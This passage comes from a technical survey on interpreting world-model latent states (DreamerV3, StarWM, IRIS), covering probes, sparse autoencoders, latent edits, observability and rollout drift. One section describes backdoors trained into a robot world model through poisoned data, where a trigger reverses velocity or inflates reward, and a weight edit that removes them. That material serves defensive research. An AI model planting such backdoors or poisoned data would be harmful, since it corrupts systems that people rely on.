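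All four scores for $h$ are within 0.005 of zero, as we would expect in that case. We therefore can't tell from this study whether $h$ stores position when the model runs through whole episodes, as it did in the Memory Maze.

The result for $z$ is more meaningful because $z$ receives the current image directly, but it is still weak. At the earlier point in training, the average error was 8.5 units with $h$ and 7.5 with $z$. Some of that improvement may come from the random 80:20 split, which could put images of the same surroundings in both the training and test sets. The images were 100 steps apart, so any such overlap is probably smaller than with consecutive frames.

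The tables in Nonaka and colleagues' paper don't support their conclusion that $h$ contains the information in non-linear form. They base it on non-linear probes improving the scores for $h$, but for position, the non-linear probe did slightly worse than the linear one at both points in training. When they tried to decode time, the non-linear probe raised the score for $h$ by about 0.0001 at one point and lowered it by 0.002 at the other. These differences are far too small to be evidence that $h$ holds the information in non-linear form.

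The scores for time, all close to zero, are also hard to interpret because the researchers describe the target both as elapsed time and as an episode count. An RSSM could track the time since an episode began, but there would be no reason for it to encode how many episodes came before.

### Shapes on a noisy background

*STARWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner experiment in a new environment called NoisyShape, where a coloured shape appears in front of a random video frame. Two of the agent's four actions change the shape's colour. The other two make the shape grow or shrink, and eventually turn it into a different shape. The shape's position and the background change at random every step, so neither can be predicted from the past. Rewards are also random, so the model has no useful reward signal to learn from.

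StarWM keeps DreamerV3's RSSM but changes its input. An attention module learns to select parts of the image that depend on the agent's actions or stay consistent over time. Only those parts reach the RSSM, while a separate network reconstructs the rest.

For the probes, the researchers ran a random policy for 500 episodes of 200 steps. They joined $h$ and $z$ from each step into a vector of 1,536 numbers and trained a three-layer network to predict each attribute from these vectors. They used 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing. The table shows the test results for states that had just received an image, averaged over three training runs. Position error is a mean squared error, with the image width and height set to 1.

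| Model | Colour | Shape | Size | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 25% | 33% | 0.071 |
| DreamerV3 | 99.9% | 69.4% | 98.9% | 0.006 |
| R2-Dreamer | 99.4% | 37.9% | 74.5% | 0.028 |
| StarWM | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.066 |

DreamerV3's latent state encoded the shape's position accurately, with an error equivalent to an $R^2$ of about 0.92, even though position was useless for predicting anything that came later. The model encoded position because it had to draw the shape in the right place. It often failed to encode which shape it was drawing, although that would have helped it predict future images. A probe can therefore accurately decode a quantity that has no value for prediction.

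The probe received $h$ and $z$ together, but we can still infer that DreamerV3 stored the position in $z_t$. The environment draws each position at random, and $h_t$ does not depend on the current image, so $h_t$ can't contain the current position. The same reasoning doesn't work for colour, because the model could predict the new colour from the previous one and the last action. Locating the colour information would have required separate probes for $h$ and $z$.

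StarWM discarded nearly all information about position. This could have been a general loss of spatial information, so the researchers also tested it in an environment where the shape moved in straight lines and bounced off the edges. There StarWM encoded position and retained it as the model ran on after the images stopped.

Discarding position does not by itself make a representation good, because the model can lose useful information too. Adding only the separate background network to DreamerV3, without the attention module or its training signals, raised the position error to 0.068, but it also lowered accuracy to 40% for shape and 52% for size.

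The researchers split the data by label rather than by episode. That is less of a problem here than in a maze, because the attributes keep changing within each episode, so recognizing an episode would reveal little about them. They compared the models with chance and with each other. These comparisons show that the training method matters, but not how much of each score a probe on an untrained RSSM would reach.

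### Looking for features without labels

A probe can only test for quantities that a researcher has thought of and can label. A sparse autoencoder looks for structure without labels. It takes an internal vector $v$ from a frozen model, turns it into a much longer list of features $c$, and rebuilds $v$ from them:

$$c=\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}v+b),\qquad \hat v=W_{\text{dec}}\,c.$$

In this version, TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights to make $\hat v$ close to $v$. Sparsity here means that only a few features are active for any given input (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026), though the original vector can still be dense.

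Suppose two units of $h$ represent three events that never happen together. Picking up a key moves the units to (1, 0), opening a door moves them to (0, 1), and falling into a pit moves them to (−1, −1). Two coordinates can't give each event its own axis, but a sparse autoencoder with three features, limited to one active at a time, can give each event its own feature. A researcher would then try to work out what each feature represents from when it is active.

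Using an autoencoder partly avoids the problem that single latent coordinates have no fixed meaning. If we rotated $h$, we could rotate the autoencoder's weights to match and get the same features with the same reconstruction error. But the method works best for things that are usually absent. A cart always has a position and a velocity, so an autoencoder might split its position into many features that each cover part of the track. Poorly chosen settings can also cause features to collapse, duplicate or absorb one another.

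### Sparse features in driving models

The most detailed recent test on world models is in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers applied several kinds of sparse dictionary to three models that predict road scenes and plan a car's movements, using activations from three layers of each. All three models are transformers rather than RSSMs, and they represent an image as a grid of patches.

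The study compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with dictionaries made of blocks. An ordinary feature is a single direction that varies only in strength, while each block contains four directions, so it can represent something that varies in more than one way. The study also introduced spatialBSF, a version of the block dictionary that lets a block contribute to neighbouring patches, which suits large objects such as roads.

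The researchers trained the dictionaries without labels, then checked them using 300 labelled camera images from 50 drives. Using 40 of these drives, they chose the single feature or block that best outlined each of four targets: cars, large vehicles, roads and traffic lights. They then scored those choices, unchanged, on 9 other drives. The table shows results for three dictionaries, averaged over all nine layers.

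| Dictionary | Variance reconstructed | Average F1 for outlining targets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 68.0% | 0.24 |
| Matryoshka sparse autoencoder | 66.8% | 0.34 |
| spatialBSF | 75.5% | 0.35 |

The Matryoshka version trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. It reconstructed the activations slightly worse than the standard version but outlined the targets much better. Good reconstruction is therefore not a reliable sign that individual features correspond to recognizable objects.

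SpatialBSF did best on both measures, but it also had more capacity. Each dictionary could use 64 units per patch. Each spatialBSF unit is a block of four numbers, so spatialBSF could use 256 numbers per patch, compared with 64 for the autoencoders.

In another check, Tao and colleagues rearranged which neighbouring patches a road block contributed to, without changing the block's activity or the overall strength of its contribution. The average F1 for roads fell from 0.67 to 0.51, so the match with the road depended on where the contributions went, not just on how strong they were.

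An average F1 of 0.35 is still low, and the test used only images that contained the target, so it would not have penalized a "car" feature that also responded to empty roads. The labels came from maps and other vision models, which can be wrong, so the scores measure only agreement with those sources. The researchers had also used the validation drives while developing their method, and only 10 of the validation images contained traffic lights.

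In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare robot policies, including some that predict future images. They sorted features into "memorized" features, which respond to particular episodes or objects; "reactive" features, which describe the current situation across many episodes; and "predictive" features, which carry information about later states or actions. They measured properties such as how many episodes each feature appeared in, then trained a classifier on examples they had checked by hand. The memorized features show the risk of naming a feature from a few striking examples, which may all come from the same episode.

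No published study seems to have applied a sparse autoencoder to an RSSM. The closest work is *WriteSAE* (2026), which develops sparse autoencoders for recurrent states. An RSSM's recurrent state $h$ would be the natural place to start because it is dense, whereas DreamerV3's categorical $z$ is already sparse.

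## Testing a reading by changing the latent state

Suppose a latent state stores the cart's position in both unit 3 and unit 17, but the decoder, the policy and the next recurrent update all give unit 17 zero weight. A probe on unit 17 would recover the position perfectly, yet the model would behave the same way if that unit held noise. A trained network could easily contain unused copies like this, because a recurrent update mixes its inputs whether or not the results are useful. To find out whether a model uses a quantity, researchers have to change the part of the latent state that encodes it and measure how the model's behavior changes.

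### Designing an intervention

In the earlier cart examples, each time step lasts 0.1 seconds. A researcher thinks that a direction in $h$ encodes the cart's velocity, and wants to test this by making the model predict as if the cart were moving 0.5 metres per second faster.

The first step is to choose how to edit $h_t$. Moving it along the weights of a velocity probe is risky, because this may change the position as well. A safer method is to simulate pairs of episodes in which the cart reaches the same position at time $t$, but 0.5 metres per second faster in one than in the other. The average difference between the two values of $h_t$ gives both a direction and a realistic length for the edit.

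Editing $h_t$ also changes $z_t$ if the researcher makes the edit before the model computes the prior, but not if the model has already sampled $z_t$. Editing $z_t$ directly is harder with categorical latents, because each variable must take one of a fixed set of values. The researcher can change the probabilities and then draw a new sample.

The researcher then runs the model forward twice from time $t$, once with the edit and once without. Both runs use the same actions and the same random numbers for sampling $z$. Otherwise they would differ by chance, and the researcher could mistake the difference for an effect of the edit. Checking that an edit of size zero produces two identical runs is an easy way to catch mistakes in the code.

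If the reading is right, the decoded cart should start in the same place in both runs, then pull ahead in the edited run by 5 centimetres per step, for a lead of 60 centimetres after 12 steps. Its colour and the background should stay the same. If the cart carries a pole, the pole will swing differently too, so the best comparison is with a simulator started from the same changed state. To test whether the policy uses velocity, the researcher can also compare the action probabilities immediately after the edit, before the two runs diverge.

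### Two ways an edit can mislead

New images can undo the edit. Suppose the researcher moves the cart half a metre to the right in the latent state, but the next camera image shows it in its original place. The new posterior may then move the cart back. The model may still have used the edited position before the image overwrote it. Running the model without images avoids this problem.

New observations don't always remove an edit, however. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock added errors to the latent state of their lunar-lander model and then gave it the true observations. After 10 steps, 64% to 93% of the error remained along directions that affect predicted observations, compared with 11% to 17% along directions that barely affect them. An ideal filter would do the reverse, since observations can only correct errors that affect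 them. The errors persist because the posterior replaces $z$ at each step but never directly corrects $h$, so an error in $h$ lasts as long as the recurrent update preserves it.

An edit can also produce a latent state unlike any that occurred in training, and the model's predictions from such a state are weak evidence of how it normally works. A plain gated recurrent unit that starts from zero keeps every entry of $h$ between −1 and 1, so setting an entry to 3 creates a state the network could never reach without the edit. Even when each entry is in range, the combination may be impossible. If a model stores the cart's position twice and uses both copies, changing only one of them gives the state two conflicting positions.

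One precaution is to keep edits no larger than the differences between real latent states. Another is to replace all of $h$ with a value the model reached in a different episode, although this also changes everything else in $h$.

### A velocity edit that worked and a position edit that didn't

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, ran an experiment close to this design. Their recurrent model, which is not an RSSM, has a hidden state of 192 numbers and predicts the motion of two colliding discs from noisy measurements. They trained it on ordinary trajectories and on others in which one disc's velocity changed partway through.

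The researchers collected 1,024 differences between hidden states with and without a velocity change, then found the few directions that best summarized them. A linear map used the discs' true state and the requested change to calculate how far to move the hidden state along each direction. They applied the edit once and ran the model for 12 steps without observations. Edits along one or two directions failed the tests, but four directions were enough.

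They then repeated the procedure on three newly trained models. A model passed if the edit succeeded in at least 80% of cases with collisions and at least 80% of cases without. Two models passed, and the third reached 71% in the cases without collisions. Random edits of the same length failed in all three. Edits aimed at the wrong disc or made at the wrong time did not reproduce the effect either.

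The controls mattered more when Liu and Chen tried to change a disc's position, because without them the edit would have looked like a success. The edited runs came close enough to the correct trajectory to pass the basic test in all three models, but so did runs with a random edit and runs with no edit. An unedited run can pass only if the requested change is small enough to fall within the test's margin of error.

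In a linear approximation of one time step, only about 2% to 3% of the velocity edit's effect stayed within the four edited directions. The rest spread through the hidden state, so the velocity result doesn't mean that the model stores velocity in four numbers. Researchers therefore have to check an edit's later effects in the model's predictions, not along the directions they changed.

### Shifting hidden states in IRIS

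Zhang applied a simpler intervention to IRIS, the transformer world model whose ball and paddle positions were decodable in Breakout. It shifts the hidden state at the transformer's fifth layer along a probe's weights:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,\hat w.$$

Here $h$ is a transformer activation rather than a recurrent state, $\hat w$ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ is the size of the shift. Zhang measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without the shift. The divergence correlated with the size of the shift at 0.96 or higher for every quantity tested, and Zhang took this as confirmation that the model uses these representations.

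The correlation is much weaker evidence than it looks. For a small shift along any direction $v$ of length 1, the divergence is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\alpha^2\,v^\top F\,v,$$

where the matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. Unless the direction has no effect at all, the divergence grows with $\alpha^2$. If the shift sizes are evenly spread from zero upwards, the correlation between $\alpha$ and $\alpha^2$ is about 0.97. A random direction would therefore give almost the same correlation as the ball's position, even if its effect were a thousand times smaller, because multiplying every divergence by a constant leaves the correlation unchanged.

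Zhang does not report a control that shifts the latent state by the same distance in random directions. If shifts along the ball direction changed the predictions much more than typical random shifts did, that would be evidence that the model uses that direction. Zhang acknowledges that shifting along a single direction is a coarse method.

Comparing the paddle with the ball is more informative. At $\alpha=40$, shifting along the paddle direction produced a divergence of 0.033 nats, about 16 times the 0.002 nats for the ball. Zhang suggests that the model relies more on the paddle's position. The difference shows that the direction of the shift matters, but shifts of equal length in the latent state may not represent equal distances on the screen. Since divergence grows with the square of the shift, a 16-fold difference could arise if the same shift moved the paddle four times as far as the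 ball. A fairer test would move both by the same number of pixels.

Both effects are also small. When Zhang instead replaced the token for the part of the image that contains the score and some bricks, the divergence exceeded 1 nat. A divergence shows that the predictions changed, but not that the predicted ball moved. Showing that would require decoding the predicted frames and measuring how far the ball moved and in which direction.

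### Editing the stochastic latent in DreamerV3

In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the most direct interventions on an RSSM to test whether correcting a world model's prediction once would also improve its later predictions. After DreamerV3 had processed 64 real images and predicted four more steps without images, they edited the prior's logits, which determine the probabilities for $z$. They left $h$ unchanged at that step, then ran the model for eight more steps with the same actions and random numbers as an unedited run.

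They compared several kinds of edit. One moved the logits along directions from linear probes, and another used a small network trained to make the edited image more accurate. As a reference, they replaced the prior's logits with those of the posterior, which had access to the real image. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how well the predicted images match the real ones in each task. The table gives the average change in score over the eight later steps.

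| Edit | Crafter | Cartpole | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe directions | +0.32 | +0.54 | +0.18 |
| Random, same length as the probe edit | −0.07 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Learned edit | −0.12 | +3.22 | +0.30 |
| Random, same length as the learned edit | −0.07 | +0.24 | −0.03 |
| Posterior logits | +1.24 | +0.92 | +1.20 |

The probe directions did better than random ones, so their effect did not come from the size of the edit alone. But the gains were small, and in Crafter the 95% confidence interval included zero. Some of the decodable information in $z$ therefore affects later predictions, at least in Cartpole and CoinRun.

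The learned edit in Cartpole beat both the random control and the posterior logits, but the network had apparently learned a general correction for errors in the world model rather than a way of moving the cart to a requested position. When Yao and colleagues set the learned network to leave the predicted image unchanged, the later predictions improved by the same 3.22 points. An edit can therefore have a large effect, and beat random edits of the same length, without supporting any particular reading.

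Yao and colleagues also traced how the effect of an edit persisted. One step after the edit, they restored either $z$ or $h$ to its value in the unedited run and continued to step 24. Restoring $z$ left most of the later effect intact, while restoring $h$ removed the effect. Restoring both recovered the unedited run exactly, as expected. The edit entered through $z$, but its effect lasted because the next update had copied it into $h$.

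Not all world models show this division. In STORM, which stores its history in a transformer's cache, restoring either the latest latent or the cache removed much but not all of the effect.

### Which directions future observations can reveal

Testing directions one at a time is slow when the latent state has hundreds of dimensions. Smolyanskiy and Shock used derivatives to calculate which small changes to the latent state would affect upcoming observations. Their model has 256 numbers in $h$ and 16 in $z$, and its observations are eight measurements of the lander, not images.

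Write $s$ for the whole latent state. Near a given $s$, a small change $x$ alters the predicted observation by $Cx$ and the next latent state by $Ax$, where $C$ and $A$ are matrices of derivatives. After $k$ steps, the change in the predicted observation is $CA^kx$. Stacking these matrices for $H$ observations gives the observability matrix:

$$\mathcal{O}_H=\begin{bmatrix}C\\ CA\\ \vdots\\ CA^{H-1}\end{bmatrix}.$$

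If $\mathcal{O}_Hx=0$, moving the latent state along $x$ changes none of those observations. The observable subspace consists of the directions orthogonal to every such $x$.

Suppose the cart's latent state holds its position, velocity and remaining fuel, and images show only its position. Then $C=(1,0,0)$ and $CA=(1,0.1,0)$. The first image depends only on position and the second also depends on velocity, so together they can reveal both. The fuel entry is zero in both rows, so neither image contains any information about fuel.

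Smolyanskiy and Shock prove this formally for linear models with Gaussian noise in every observation. Their proof uses Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of the observations depends on the state. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise in the stacked observations, the Fisher information is

$$J=\mathcal{O}_H^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathcal{O}_H.$$

For any direction $x$, the quantity $x^\top Jx$ is the squared length of $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathcal{O}_Hx$, so this quantity is zero exactly when $\mathcal{O}_Hx=0$. The observations therefore carry some information about every direction in the observable subspace and none about directions orthogonal to it.

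The theorem doesn't quantify the information in the observations, and it doesn't rule out learning about fuel indirectly. If fast carts have usually burned more fuel, an image that reveals velocity is also evidence about fuel, but only through the correlation already assumed in the model.

An RSSM is not linear, so Smolyanskiy and Shock checked the result with an intervention. They moved latent states from five saved versions of their model along observable and unobservable directions, using shifts of equal length, and ran the model forward for 25 steps. The unobservable shifts typically changed the predicted observations only 1% to 2% as much as the observable ones, and the difference held for all three shift sizes they tried. Using equal lengths makes this a good example of a matched control.

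### The Reward Observability Fraction

The same method can show how much of what the reward predictor responds to is observable. Let $r$ be the gradient of the predicted reward, the direction in which a small change to the latent state raises it fastest. If $P$ projects a vector onto the observable subspace, the Reward Observability Fraction (ROF) is

$$\mathrm{ROF}=\frac{\lVert Pr\rVert^2}{\lVert r\rVert^2}.$$

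In the cart example, suppose the predicted reward is position plus fuel. The gradient is $(1,0,1)$, and only its first component is observable, so the ROF is 0.5. Like distances between latent states, the ROF depends on units. If the model stored position in centimetres, the gradient would be $(0.01,0,1)$ and the ROF would fall to about 0.0001.

To remove this dependence, Smolyanskiy and Shock rescaled the latent state by its covariance across validation data, so that no invertible linear change of coordinates affects the result. In 22 lunar-lander runs, the ROF rose from 0.20–0.37 to 0.85–0.93. Most of the apparently unobservable part of the gradient lay along directions in which real latent states hardly vary. Rescaling also nearly eliminated some differences. For example, halving the size of $h$ had seemed to raise the ROF by 0.098, but the difference after rescaling was only 0.007.

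In the one comparison that held up, the researchers trained versions of the model whose reward predictor received only $z$, the part of the latent state that observations correct directly. The ROF rose from 0.221 to 0.280 in one pair of runs and from 0.196 to 0.284 in another. After they rescaled the second pair, the ROF still rose, from 0.836 to 0.881. Restricting the reward predictor to $z$ therefore makes its predictions depend more on what observations can reveal.

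In the first pair, the restriction also lowered the lander's average return at the end of training from 158 to 124. This would make sense if the reward predictor normally uses some history from $h$, but the experiment doesn't show what that history contains.

### Failed predictions of collapse

In the first two versions of their paper, Smolyanskiy and Shock made the much stronger claim that the ROF, and a composite score built on it, could predict how well a planner would perform with a given saved model. They withdrew it after testing more training runs.

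They hoped to stop planning from collapsing during training. In a collapse, the lander's return rises, peaks and then falls sharply, even while the world model's predictions on recorded data keep improving. In one set of eight runs with different random seeds, five collapsed. With one seed, the same configuration collapsed on one type of graphics processor but not on another.

The original claim rested on a single run, where the correlation between ROF and return was −0.71. In other runs the correlation was as high as +0.79, and both positive and negative correlations occurred whether or not the run collapsed. The researchers also fixed a warning rule based on falls in ROF, then applied it to 13 new runs. It caught two collapses, missed seven and raised one false alarm.

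They then tried 27 measurements of the model, including prediction errors and several properties of its derivatives. They summarized each in four ways, such as its final value and its trend over training, which gave 108 candidates. With so many candidates and only 17 runs, some will correlate with collapse by chance, so they compared the results with those from shuffled data. None of the 108 passed this test. The best candidate had a correlation of 0.82 on the original runs, but on 12 new runs its correlations with two measures of performance were −0.17 and −0.09.

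These results do not contradict the theorem about observable directions, but they show that even an exact statement about a latent state may not predict how an agent will behave. All 108 summaries used recorded data or short rollouts that started from that data, while collapse happens over hundreds of steps in which the planner chooses the actions.

### What edits to the weights reveal

Researchers can also change the weights that update and use the latent state. In *ADE*, He and Zhang (2026) developed a way to remove unwanted behaviour from a trained RSSM by calculating new weights directly, without further training. They tested it mainly on the first version of Dreamer, using three simulated robots.

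They trained the models on a million normal transitions mixed with two kinds of bad data. The first kind contained a backdoor, a rare trigger in the robot's state that changed what happened next. In one version, the trigger together with a particular action reversed the robot's velocity, and in another it added 100 to the reward. The second kind came from outdated physics, with either a tenth of the normal friction or twice the normal body mass.

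Analytical Dynamics Excision (ADE) edits three groups of weights. The first handles incoming information and includes the posterior, the first layer of the decoder, and the layer through which $z$ and the action enter the recurrent update. The second consists of the prior's mean and the reward predictor. The third carries $h$ from one step to the next. He and Zhang tested the edit on a one-legged hopping robot, leaving out one group at a time.

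| Weights left unedited | Main result |
|---|---|
| Incoming information, posterior and decoder | The trigger reversed predicted velocity in every test, compared with none after the full edit |
| Prior's mean and reward predictor | Prediction error over 50 steps rose by 63% to 80% |
| Recurrent weights for $h$ | The backdoors stayed removed, but the model no longer clearly favoured normal body mass over doubled mass |

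The last row uses an index from −1 to 1 that is positive when the model predicts normal physics better than outdated physics. For body mass, the index was 0.33 with the full edit and 0.01 without the recurrent edit. This suggests that the backdoor depends mainly on the current input, while the outdated physics also depends on what $h$ carries forward.

The experiment doesn't show exactly where either is stored. The first group combines three sets of weights, so we can't tell which of them the backdoor needs. Also, blocking a path stops information from having an effect even if the information is stored somewhere else.

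A second experiment gives better evidence about $h$. He and Zhang started two simulations of the hopping robot in the same state and applied the same 15 actions, with normal body mass in one and doubled mass in the other. They then gave the model the same observation after both histories and had it predict 30 more steps with the same actions. Any difference between the predictions had to come from the history, which affects them only through $h$. This changes $h$ more naturally than adding a vector does, because the model produces both values of $h$ itself.

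ADE reduced the prediction error after the doubled-mass history by 32% over steps 6 to 30. To check whether some of this improvement came from better handling of the sudden jump to a normal observation, the researchers created jumps of the same size under normal physics. ADE reduced the error significantly more after the doubled-mass history than after these jumps. The edited model also still responded to changes in the actions, so the edit had not simply made its predictions less sensitive to everything.

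There is less evidence for DreamerV3 because He and Zhang tested only one training run per type of bad data. The edit also removed both backdoors from DreamerV3. For doubled body mass, however, it raised the index only from −0.17 to zero, compared with 0.46 for a model trained on clean data. The 50-step prediction error did not change. Either DreamerV3 stores outdated physics in a form that this edit doesn't change, or the fixed settings from the first Dreamer were wrong for it.

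## Whether a reading still holds in imagined rollouts

Most probing results come from posterior states, which the model computes using each new image. In the imagined rollouts used for planning and policy learning, each $z_t$ comes from the prior instead, so a reading that holds for posterior states may fail there.

### How a rollout can lose a detail

Suppose a car's camera shows a parked truck ahead. The encoder receives the image, so $z_t$ can encode the truck. The next step is imagined and has no image, so the recurrent update has to carry information about the truck into $h_{t+1}$, and the prior has to use $h_{t+1}$ to predict a $z_{t+1}$ consistent with the truck being there. If both variables lose that information, later imagined steps can't recover it.

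Small errors in the prior accumulate quickly over a rollout. Suppose a single two-valued latent variable is the model's only record of the truck, and each sample from the prior flips it with probability 0.05. After 15 steps, the variable is correct with probability $\tfrac12(1+0.9^{15})\approx0.60$, little better than guessing. Yet if the posterior gives the correct value probability 1 and the prior gives it 0.95, the KL divergence is only $\ln(1/0.95)\approx0.05$ nats. In DreamerV3, that divergence produces no gradient as long as the total stays below 1 nat.

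The KL term also compares the prior with the posterior after only one step, so it doesn't directly penalize errors that appear ten steps into a rollout. *DreamTest* (2026), which trains a simulator for testing reinforcement-learning agents, therefore adds latent overshooting, the multi-step term that PlaNet's designers tried and left out.

Giving the posterior better information does not necessarily help the prior. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave three world models the true velocities of a cart and pole along with the images. Rollouts over 10 steps became more accurate in TD-MPC2 and LeWM, but in DreamerV3, rollout consistency fell from 63.8% to 37.9%. This may be because the velocities reached the RSSM's posterior but not its prior.

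A reading can weaken during a rollout even when the model is working correctly. If a traffic light changes at random, a good prior should spread its probability over the colours, and a probe for the colour should get worse. The prior can also be too spread out, because the filtering objective can inflate estimated randomness. A fair test therefore needs a detail that the past and the actions determine. Some models retain such details. StarWM's latent state, for example, kept track of a bouncing shape after the images stopped.

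### Obstacles in a driving simulator

*The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (Kwon, Delavari and colleagues, 2026) tests whether information about obstacles survives in an RSSM's rollouts. The model was trained on 96,000 frames of expert driving in the CARLA simulator and had a 256-dimensional recurrent state and a stochastic latent of 64 Gaussian variables. To avoid obstacles, a planner sampled 500 action sequences, ran each forward for 15 imagined steps, and refined the search around the best 50.

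The researchers trained a small network jointly with the world model to predict from $h$ and $z$ whether an obstacle is present. This pushed the latent state to encode obstacles, so the experiment tests whether rollouts preserve that information, but not whether an RSSM would encode it without being trained to.

They then collected 100 sequences with an obstacle and 100 without. They applied the frozen obstacle probe to the posterior state at the frame where the car encountered the obstacle. From that state, they ran the model forward using the agent's planned actions and applied the probe at each imagined step.

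They scored the probe by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen sequence with an obstacle a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. They also measured logit separation, the difference in the probe's average logit (its estimated log-odds that an obstacle is present) between the two kinds of sequence.

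| State | AUC | Logit separation |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.851 | 4.89 |
| Prior, 1 step | 0.788 | 3.59 |
| Prior, 5 steps | 0.768 | 3.01 |
| Prior, 10 steps | 0.742 | 2.54 |
| Prior, 15 steps | 0.707 | 2.11 |

Over 15 steps, the separation fell by 57%. AUC also fell, and because it depends only on the order of the scores, this shows that the probe became worse at distinguishing the two kinds of scene. The fall in separation alone could have come from all the scores shrinking towards zero.

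When the simulator supplied obstacle coordinates, the agent avoided all 28 obstacles in 11 episodes. When the researchers removed the six mechanisms that relied on these coordinates, it avoided none of the nine obstacles on one test route. They also made the planner prefer latent states typical of clear roads. This preference clearly separated posterior states with and without obstacles, but the agent still avoided none.

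Fading obstacle information may not be the whole reason. The six mechanisms included a steering override and preset manoeuvres, so removing them also removed some of the available actions. The AUC is also calculated across different scenes, so it doesn't show whether the reading distinguishes between actions in the same scene, which is what a planner needs. Even with an AUC of 1, the planner would have no basis for changing lanes if the imagined obstacle looked equally threatening from both lanes.

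The study used one model trained with a single random seed, three fixed routes and stationary obstacles. Kwon and colleagues present it as a case study and leave open whether DreamerV3 has the same problem.

### Lost information or a changed code

The obstacle probe was trained only on posterior states, so its AUC may be falling because the rollout has lost information about the obstacle or because prior states encode it differently. For example, a posterior state might encode a truck mostly in $z$, while an imagined state encodes it mostly in $h$. A probe that gives most of its weight to $z$ would do badly on the imagined state even if the information were intact. *UWM-JEPA* (2026), which studies a different type of world model, measures information loss by how much frozen probes get worse once observations stop. Its measure has the same ambiguity.

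Kwon and colleagues argue that a fixed difference between posterior and prior states would lower the AUC only at the first step, whereas the AUC kept falling. This is evidence against a fixed difference, but the code could still change gradually during the rollout. Nearly half of the total loss in separation came at the first step, where the model switches from posterior to prior and where we would expect a change of code to have a large effect.

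As the researchers say, the natural next test is to train a probe on prior states. One way is to start rollouts from posterior states in recorded drives, replay the recorded actions, and label each imagined state by whether an obstacle was present at the same moment in the recording. Each rollout depth should have its own probe, trained on some drives and tested on others.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ATM*, use a similar design for models that are not RSSMs. They train one probe on real transitions and another on predicted ones, then test each probe on both kinds. Their probes decode actions, but the same comparison would work for obstacles. The table shows the expected results on prior states after 15 steps.

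| Probe | If the information is lost | If only the code has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on posterior states | Low AUC | Low AUC |
| Trained on prior states | Low AUC | High AUC |

The test should also include posterior states from the same later moments as the imagined states. Kwon and colleagues compared every imagined state with the posterior at the original encounter, so some of the decline could come from the car moving relative to the obstacle.

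A changed code would still matter for planning. An RSSM's reward predictor is trained on posterior states, so it could make errors on prior states, as the old probe does. A policy trained on imagined rollouts, however, could adapt to the new code.

Some evidence suggests that predicted latents can stay informative. *Mind the Gap* (2026) trained an image decoder for LeWorldModel, which is not an RSSM, first on encoded latents and then on both encoded and predicted latents. The decoder still produced recognizable images from predicted latents, with a moderate loss of quality.

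Probe results for an RSSM also depend on whether the probe receives the posterior's probabilities or a sample. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tried to decode a task variable from DreamerV3 at four points in training. The posterior's logits passed the decoding test at all four points, while the sampled $z$, the recurrent state $h$, and the two combined never passed. Since the next recurrent update receives the sample, a detail that can be decoded only from the logits may never enter the rollout. However, the main probes were linear, so the sample and $h$ might still have held the variable in a nonlinear form.

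### Rollouts that drift towards familiar states

A rollout can also move away from what would really happen while remaining plausible at every step. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Biased Dreams*, using RSSMs with either Gaussian or categorical latents. They trained each version on four simulated control tasks, with five random seeds per task.

Epistemic uncertainty was estimated from ensemble disagreement, which is how much predictions differ among five networks trained to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Disagreement tends to be high where training data are scarce, because few examples there push the networks toward the same prediction.

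For each trained model, the researchers picked ten starting states with very low disagreement and ten with very high disagreement, which they treated as familiar and unfamiliar. They ran ten 50-step rollouts from each, letting the policy choose actions from the imagined states. They then replayed those actions in the simulator from the corresponding physical state and measured how far the robot's body positions were from the predicted ones.

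The physical error grew during imagined rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starts. Disagreement stayed low from familiar starts, while from unfamiliar starts it began high but quickly fell to the same low level. When the model instead predicted only one step ahead from each new posterior state, its predictions stayed accurate from familiar starts and improved from unfamiliar ones as observations arrived.

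Imagined rollouts consistently overestimated the real reward for the same actions, while one-step predictions from posterior states were accurate. This comparison used 1,000 random starting states per trained model.

Berger and colleagues explain these results by an attractor effect, in which rollouts drift towards regions of latent space that were common in training. Disagreement is low in those regions even if the real robot is in a different state. Since a trained policy often visits high-reward states, this drift could also make the predicted rewards too high. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the errors.

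| Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Physical error grows while disagreement stays low or falls | Measured over 500 rollouts in each setting |
| Imagined rollouts overestimate reward | Measured over 5,000 rollouts in each setting |
| Rollouts drift towards familiar regions | Two-dimensional plots of selected rollouts |

The plots use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the latent states vary most. In the Gaussian version, this reduces 230 numbers to two, so states that overlap in a plot may be far apart in other directions. The plots also show only the best-performing run for each task. The researchers describe the drift as an observation rather than a definitive finding.

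The unfamiliar starts were chosen for their high disagreement, so some of the later fall in disagreement could be regression to the mean. The familiar starts don't have this problem. The decoder for body positions was trained on posterior states, so part of the physical error could arise because imagined states encode positions differently, as with the obstacle probe.

The reward result doesn't depend on that decoder, and the policy learns from the predicted rewards. Drift could explain the overestimates, but so could the simulator replaying the actions without feedback, because a robot that starts to stumble can't correct itself. When a policy already earns close to the maximum, almost any such mistake lowers the real reward.

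Rollout errors are not always large. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) tested a non-RSSM world model on recorded actions. After 15 planner steps, or 75 environment steps, the model's latent prediction error was 19% of the error from assuming nothing moved.

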